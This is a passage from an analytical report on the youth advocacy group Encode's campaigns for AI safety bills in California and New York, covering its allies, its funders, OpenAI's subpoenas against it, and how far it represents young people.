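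Support for CalCompute is also weak evidence of anyone's view of catastrophic risk. The Chamber of Progress praised CalCompute in 2024 while opposing the rest of SB 1047. It also used the argument about concentrated power against the bill, claiming that it would "entrench the largest incumbent players" and slow the "equitable diffusion" of AI's benefits.

The Future of Life Institute, which supported SB 1047 because of catastrophic risk, shared the justice groups' concern about corporate power. It warned that private donations to CalCompute would probably come from the companies the bill was meant to regulate, and might give them influence over CalCompute. It wanted the state to rely on public money where possible. SB 53 nevertheless lets the University of California accept private donations if it hosts the cluster.

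Consumer Watchdog, a California consumer group, introduced SB 1047 by asking readers to imagine that Facebook had been required 20 years earlier to show that its products were safe. Encode made a similar argument from social media. But Consumer Watchdog isn't on either of the two lists for SB 1047, so a group could make a sympathetic case in public without registering support.

### Encode's fact sheet on the RAISE Act

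New York has no equivalent of California's committee lists, so evidence of groups' positions there comes from separate statements. The arts organisation Dance/NYC, the Tech Oversight Project and the parents who wrote to Governor Hochul supported the RAISE Act. None of them is a civil-rights or AI ethics organisation.

Besides Billen's statement when the act passed, Encode's part in the New York campaign included a fact sheet, *The RAISE Act: Myth vs. Facts*. It answers twelve objections that Encode expected from "industry associations and groups that ideologically oppose all regulation". Four concern start-ups, open-source models, competition with China and companies leaving the state. Others are that the bill is too vague, too much like SB 1047, or unnecessary because Congress will act. None concerns race or discrimination, so Encode apparently saw no need to prepare for justice-oriented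 critics.

Two of the objections resemble arguments an ethics-oriented critic might make. One is that the risks are too speculative. Encode replied that expert reports had found growing evidence for them, and that OpenAI had described its own models as "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. This is a fair answer to someone who doubts that the danger is real, but it doesn't address the view that documented discrimination should come first even if it is.

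The other objection is that lawmakers should regulate the products built with AI models, because regulating the models is like regulating electric motors instead of cars. Encode answered that a model can write malicious code or help with a weapon without anyone building a product around it. That is true of weapons but much less true of discrimination, so Encode's answer justifies a frontier bill but doesn't remove the need for rules on use. The fact sheet supports such rules in principle, since it says elsewhere that the state should regulate both the development and the use of AI.

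### Acceptance, shared targets or indifference?

More ethics-oriented groups supported SB 53 than SB 1047, although SB 1047 did much more about catastrophic risk. This suggests that they hadn't come to accept catastrophic risk as a cause of their own. The evidence isn't conclusive, because SB 53 also had the governor's experts behind it and a campaign with another year's experience, and advances in AI between the two bills may have changed some minds. Common Sense Media may have accepted part of Encode's case, since it praised SB 53 on safety and security grounds and didn't mention children. Mitchell and Wiley may have done so too, but catastrophe was only a small part of the platform they signed.

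Cooperation on shared goals explains more of the record. EyesOnOpenAI and Encode both wanted answers from OpenAI, and the child-safety groups and Encode both wanted states to keep their power to regulate AI. The California bills contained something useful for unions, whistleblower advocates and critics of concentrated markets, whatever they thought about AI escaping control. This explanation also fits the Electronic Frontier Foundation's pattern of agreeing with Encode on some bills and disagreeing on others. But a group can have more than one motive, and the committee's analysis doesn't include most of the supporters' letters.

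The positions of the ACLU, AI Now, DAIR and the Algorithmic Justice League are the hardest to determine. They may have been indifferent, since neither California bill did much about discrimination or threatened existing protections against it. But a group might also be missing from the lists of supporters and opponents because it disliked a bill too mildly to fight it, approved of it but had no lobbyist in Sacramento, or was working on something else. Their response to a frontier AI bill that also required tests for discrimination, as Encode's 2023 licensing plan would have done, might show whether they are uninterested in all frontier rules or only in those that leave discrimination out.

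## Who funds these groups, and for whom do they speak?

Unlike the ethics-oriented critics, the investors who fought SB 1047 complained that the bill's supporters were serving effective altruism, the movement whose donors pay for much of the work on catastrophic AI risk. Whether that was fair to Encode depends partly on who was funding it, and when.

### Encode's donors by year

In its early years Encode was not a separate legal organisation. *Encode Justice*, a profile by the conservative research project InfluenceWatch, describes Encode as a project of Future Incubator, which the left-wing group March On ran with its youth-led Future Coalition. In this arrangement, called fiscal sponsorship, an established charity takes in donations for a young group and reports them in its own tax return. Tax filings are therefore a poor guide to what Encode received in those years. Donors' grant pages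 and Encode's own lists of funders are better evidence.

In 2023 Revanur named the Omidyar Network as her group's main funder. That October, InfluenceWatch also listed America's Promise Alliance, the We Are Family Foundation, individual donors and the Princeton Prize in Race Relations, an award for high-school students. None of the organisations listed works mainly on catastrophic risk, and the prize fits a group that began by campaigning against a biased bail algorithm.

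The first known grants from safety-oriented donors came in 2024. Future of Life Institute's *2024 Grants* lists one to Encode for general support, and the institute's *Encode* (2025) gives the amount as $250,000. The other donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) recommended $50,000 for Encode Justice, and its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommended $500,000.

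| Period | Donor | Amount for Encode |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Omidyar Network (main funder), America's Promise Alliance, We Are Family Foundation, Princeton Prize, individuals | Not known |
| Second half of 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | None |
| 2024 | Future of Life Institute | $250,000 |
| Second half of 2024 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $50,000 |
| 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $516,000 |

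The three recommended grants total $816,000. Some recommendations never become grants, but Encode names both organisations among its funders, so it received at least some of the money. The two donors aren't fully independent of each other, because Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute.

Encode's legal status changed over the same period. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund named the March On Foundation as the charity to receive the money. In 2025 it named Encode AI Corporation, which Congress.wiki's *Encode AI Corporation* describes as a 501(c)(4). US tax law lets a 501(c)(4) lobby much more freely than an ordinary charity and doesn't require it to publish its donors' names.

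Encode publishes the names of some of its funders. The list on its 2026 website drops the Omidyar Network and adds the Heising-Simons Foundation, the Archewell Foundation and the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund, which has made grants to several youth groups. A shorter version on the same site names three funders and leaves out both of the safety-oriented ones. Neither version gives amounts, so it is impossible to say what share of Encode's income comes from people worried about catastrophe.

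### How Tallinn's money reached the sponsors

The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks a panel of "recommenders" to estimate how much good each extra dollar would do at each organisation that applies. Tallinn then decides how far to defer to each recommender, and an algorithm turns the estimates into grant amounts. The method tends to favour a group that one recommender is excited about over one that they all mildly like (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

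That helps explain Encode's result in 2025. The fund had divided its panel into a main track and two smaller ones, called Freedom and Fairness. The three people on the Freedom track recommended $504,000 of Encode's $516,000, and the six on the main track recommended the other $12,000. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who had defended SB 1047 at length, was on the Freedom track, but the fund doesn't say which of the three members wanted to support Encode.

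The Fairness track recommended nothing for Encode in either year. In 2025 its money went to recipients such as a responsible-AI laboratory at Cornell University and the AI & Democracy Foundation. The lack of a recommendation does not necessarily mean that the track's members thought Encode had stopped working on fairness. They recommended only $1.8 million in total that year, and may have thought that Encode would do well enough without their support. They also recommended $19,000 for the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53 and has no history of work on bias.

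Tallinn also funded other sponsors of the California bills. In 2024 the fund recommended $1.6 million for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, more than thirty times what it recommended for Encode. In the 2025 round, the Secure AI Project received an advance of $520,000, more than the panel finally recommended. So Tallinn donated to two of the three sponsors of each bill. The third sponsor of both bills, Economic Security California Action, isn't on the fund's list for 2024 or 2025.

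All these grants were for general support, so the organisations could spend them as they liked. There is no evidence that Tallinn had any say in what the bills contained, but a donor can still affect a campaign through general support, because it pays for the staff who run it.

### What the order of events can prove

Revanur announced in May 2023 that her group, Encode, was changing direction. Its first known safety-oriented grant came at least seven months later. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Encode nothing in the second half of 2023, though the fund was already supporting the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Encode also wrote its licensing letter with the Future of Life Institute in October 2023, before the institute's first known grant to Encode.

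This is good evidence, though not proof, against the simplest suspicion, that donors paid a group of racial-justice campaigners to change their focus. An individual could have made a private gift earlier, or Revanur could have known that money was available for work on catastrophic risk before any of it reached her. Her own account, that using ChatGPT showed her how wrong she had been, explains the timing without either possibility.

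The order of events is much weaker evidence about what happened afterwards. Donors usually look for groups that already agree with them, and their money then lets those groups grow. Encode's 2025 recommendation was larger than its two known 2024 grants combined, and by then Encode was lobbying in Washington under its own name. Gandhi filed a report that July showing $50,000 in federal lobbying expenses (U.S. Senate, 2025). Without the safety-oriented donors, Encode might have held the same views but had far fewer people to promote them.

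One way to look for the donors' influence is to see which work Encode continued. In 2025 it still campaigned on sexual deepfakes and companion chatbots, which are not usual causes for donors worried about human extinction. But most of the eight "recent wins" listed on its 2026 website suit those donors well. Three are frontier laws, including Illinois's SB 315. Encode says it helped to pass that law and appeared beside Governor JB Pritzker at the signing, but does not say how it helped. Another win is a provision in a 2024 defence act that always requires positive action by the president to launch a nuclear weapon. A fifth is report language directing the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to prioritise research on making AI reliable and understandable over deploying it in defence systems.

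Of the other three, the work on OpenAI's restructuring and the opposition to a federal ban on state AI laws served both concerns, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act is about a present harm. None of the eight is about biased decisions. One would expect this pattern if donors had influenced Encode's priorities, but also if Revanur had meant what she said in 2023.

### "EA just doing EA things"

The best-known version of the charge came from Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator. In the summer of 2024, somebody posted a list of organisations that supported SB 1047 and had links to effective altruism, including some that Tallinn funded. Goldman reported that Tan replied, "EA just doing EA things".

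This claim had some basis. The Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill, had received money from Open Philanthropy, a large funder with well-known ties to the movement. The evidence about Encode was weaker at the time. Tallinn's first known recommendation for it dates from the second half of 2024, when the campaign was well under way, and the Future of Life Institute's grant could have come at any point that year.

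The charge is also right that people connected with effective altruism paid for much of the campaign, but wrong to conclude from this that the bill was bad. Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz invest in AI companies and had an obvious interest in defeating the bill, but that doesn't refute their worries about open models. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, made the same mistake about the bill's opponents when he told Bloomberg that venture capitalists would probably oppose it "irrespective of its content".

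A campaigner's funding matters more when they ask to be trusted because of who they are. Revanur introduced herself to legislators as the founder of a youth movement. If donors had chosen the movement's position, legislators would have been hearing from donors while believing they were hearing from young people.

Encode doesn't seem to have answered Tan directly, and Gandhi's comments in Goldman's article weren't about effective altruism. The nearest thing to an answer is the funding rule in Encode's *Donate*. The group says it takes no money from corporations, foreign governments or executives at frontier AI companies. It does accept donations from other employees of those companies, and says it has received some from people at all of them who want their industry regulated.

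This rule addresses a different worry, that AI companies might buy influence over their critics. It doesn't address the influence of a movement or a single wealthy donor. It also covers executives but not investors. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Anthropic then supported SB 53. A donor to two of the bill's sponsors therefore had a financial interest in a company that the bill regulates. It is hard to say whether the law helps or hurts that interest. It burdens Anthropic somewhat, but it also forces competitors to publish safety policies of the kind Anthropic already had. Tallinn was worrying publicly about AI catastrophe long before Anthropic existed, so the investment probably doesn't explain his grants. Still, Encode would have a better answer to its critics if it stated in its policy how it treats such donors.

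### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI suspected that Elon Musk was backing Encode. Musk had co-founded OpenAI, left in 2018 and later sued it over its restructuring. Encode filed a brief in December 2024 supporting his attempt to block the restructuring. During the lawsuit OpenAI sent subpoenas, or legal demands for evidence, to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, according to Landymore in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*.

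On 10 October 2025, Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home at dinner time with a subpoena from OpenAI. He said he had kept quiet until Newsom signed SB 53 to avoid distracting from the bill. OpenAI sought information about Encode's funders and any contact with Musk, as well as Calvin's private messages about SB 53, including those with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode, and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics while the legislature was still debating a bill to regulate it. fundsforNGOs' *OpenAI Faces Backlash Over Alleged Intimidation of Small AI Policy Nonprofit* (2025) reported the accusation the next day.

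Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on X that Encode had been quick to take Musk's side in court and had not fully disclosed its funding. He said it was fair to ask whether the group was working with an OpenAI competitor.

Kwon had a point about the funding. Encode had voluntarily entered a lawsuit between two rich opponents, and a court might well want to know if one of them was paying for its brief. Musk also had a remote financial connection to Encode, since he gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015 and the institute gave Encode $250,000 nine years later. That is far too little to show that Musk was behind Encode, but it gives the question some basis. The demand for messages about SB 53 is much harder to defend, because a California bill on safety disclosures had nothing to do with whether OpenAI had broken its promises to Musk.

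OpenAI's treatment of the Midas Project, Encode's ally in questioning the restructuring, suggests that OpenAI was seeking information broadly. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told an interviewer that OpenAI had asked for every text message and document his group had on the restructuring, and about every former employee and congressional office it had spoken to. Kwon said the group had "suddenly" formed around the time Musk sued. Johnston answered that it was 19 months old, had never taken money from Musk, and had criticised Musk's company xAI so harshly that OpenAI looked "saintly in comparison". Landymore reports that Johnston later said insurers had refused to cover the Midas Project after reading about the case, which could harm a small non-profit more than the subpoena itself.

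Calvin said he sent OpenAI a written objection, refused to hand over his messages about the bill and never heard back. OpenAI isn't publicly known to have asked a court to make him comply, or to have found any money from Musk. It completed its restructuring later that October, and Encode now lists an improved outcome among its wins.

The episode did Encode little harm in the end and may have helped it, by making a small group look important enough for a very large company to fear. It also showed the risk of incomplete disclosure. If Encode had already published each donor's name and the amount given, Kwon's question would have had a public answer, and OpenAI would have found it harder to give a respectable reason for its other demands.

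### From 900 members to ten staff

Encode's early claim to represent young people depended on its size. It reported steady growth from the 20 or 30 students of its first campaign to about 600 in May 2023, and Revanur told the Bulletin it had 900 around the end of that year. These figures are rough. InfluenceWatch still gave "over 600" in October 2023, so either the group grew by half in a few months or one of the figures was out of date.

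Encode does not appear to have published rules on joining, dues or voting, so it is also unclear who counted as a member. The group may have counted someone who signed up online the same as someone who ran a chapter for two years. It did count its wider audience separately, saying that its workshops had reached more than 15,000 students.

By 2026 Encode had stopped making this kind of claim. On its website it calls itself "a small advocacy team" that fights "to make AI work for the American people". It lists ten staff, seven of them in Washington, and gives no membership figure. In 2021 the members of its executive team were all students.

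Revanur is now 21 or 22, judging by the ages she has given, and a staff biography describes her as a senior at Stanford. Gandhi helped write AI 2030, and none of its writers was older than 22 in May 2024, so he can't be more than 25. He has a computer science degree and has held technical jobs at NASA, Deloitte and a nuclear energy company, according to Encode. He and Billen are co-executive directors. Encode doesn't give the ages of its other staff, who include two lawyers, a director of Californian policy and several policy advisers. "Youth-led" is still a fair description of Encode's leaders, but it is no longer much of a guide to how the organisation works.

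There is also no public sign that Encode's members ever decided its policy. A union that supports a bill can usually point to elected officers or a vote of delegates. Revanur founded Encode and is still its president, and by her account its change in 2023 began with a change in her own thinking. Hundreds of students may have agreed with her, but there is no record that anyone asked them. This is normal for an advocacy group. Nobody elected the leaders of Human Rights Watch either, and legislators listen to them for what they know. But it means that Encode's 900 members were evidence that young people were interested in AI, not that they had authorized Encode to support SB 1047 on their behalf.

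Counting each youth group as a separate voice can also overstate their independence. InfluenceWatch listed Revanur as a core team member of Design It For Us in 2023, the year that coalition joined her letter to congressional leaders. She was also a summer fellow at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, her co-author Marc Rotenberg's organisation. Activists in a small field naturally know one another, and shared staff make joint letters easier to organise, but a letter signed by ten groups may therefore represent fewer than ten separate judgements.

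### What other young people think

Polls are a better guide to what young Americans want, and they suggest that jobs are a major concern. In the Harvard Youth Poll of autumn 2025, 59% of Americans aged 18 to 29 said that AI threatened their job prospects, while 31% said the same of immigration. A Gallup survey of people aged 13 to 28, published in spring 2025, found more mixed feelings about AI in general, with 41% anxious about it and 36% excited by it.

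AI 2030 took the worry about jobs seriously, but Encode's later campaigns reflect it much less. None of Encode's eight wins is a law on employment, although defeating the federal ban did protect the states' freedom to pass one. Encode could reply that a poll on job prospects doesn't show how people would weigh unemployment against an engineered pandemic, and that people can want protection from a danger they seldom think about. Both points are fair reasons to think Encode may be right about what young people need, but they don't show that it says what young people would say.

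No independent poll appears to have asked young Americans about SB 53 or the RAISE Act by name. The surveys from the SB 1047 campaign covered voters of all ages.

Young activists have openly opposed each other on other technology bills. Design It For Us campaigned for the federal Kids Online Safety Act, which would have made platforms take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors. In July 2024 the American Civil Liberties Union brought about 300 high-school students to Congress to lobby against the same bill. The students feared that platforms would protect themselves by removing material on subjects such as sexuality and reproductive health, which some teenagers can't safely ask about at home. Sarah Philips of Fight for the Future had raised a similar fear about the 2023 online-safety bills.

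Both sides could truthfully tell legislators that they represented young people, because some teenagers had suffered from what platforms showed them and others depended on what they found there. The two sides disagreed about values, and their members' age could not settle that.

The frontier bills have not produced a split like this. One likely reason is that they require nothing of ordinary users. A teenager can lose access to a website because of a badly written online-safety law, but is unlikely to notice whether OpenAI has published a safety framework. So the lack of opposition may mean that young people agree with Encode about catastrophic risk, or only that most of them have never heard of the bills.
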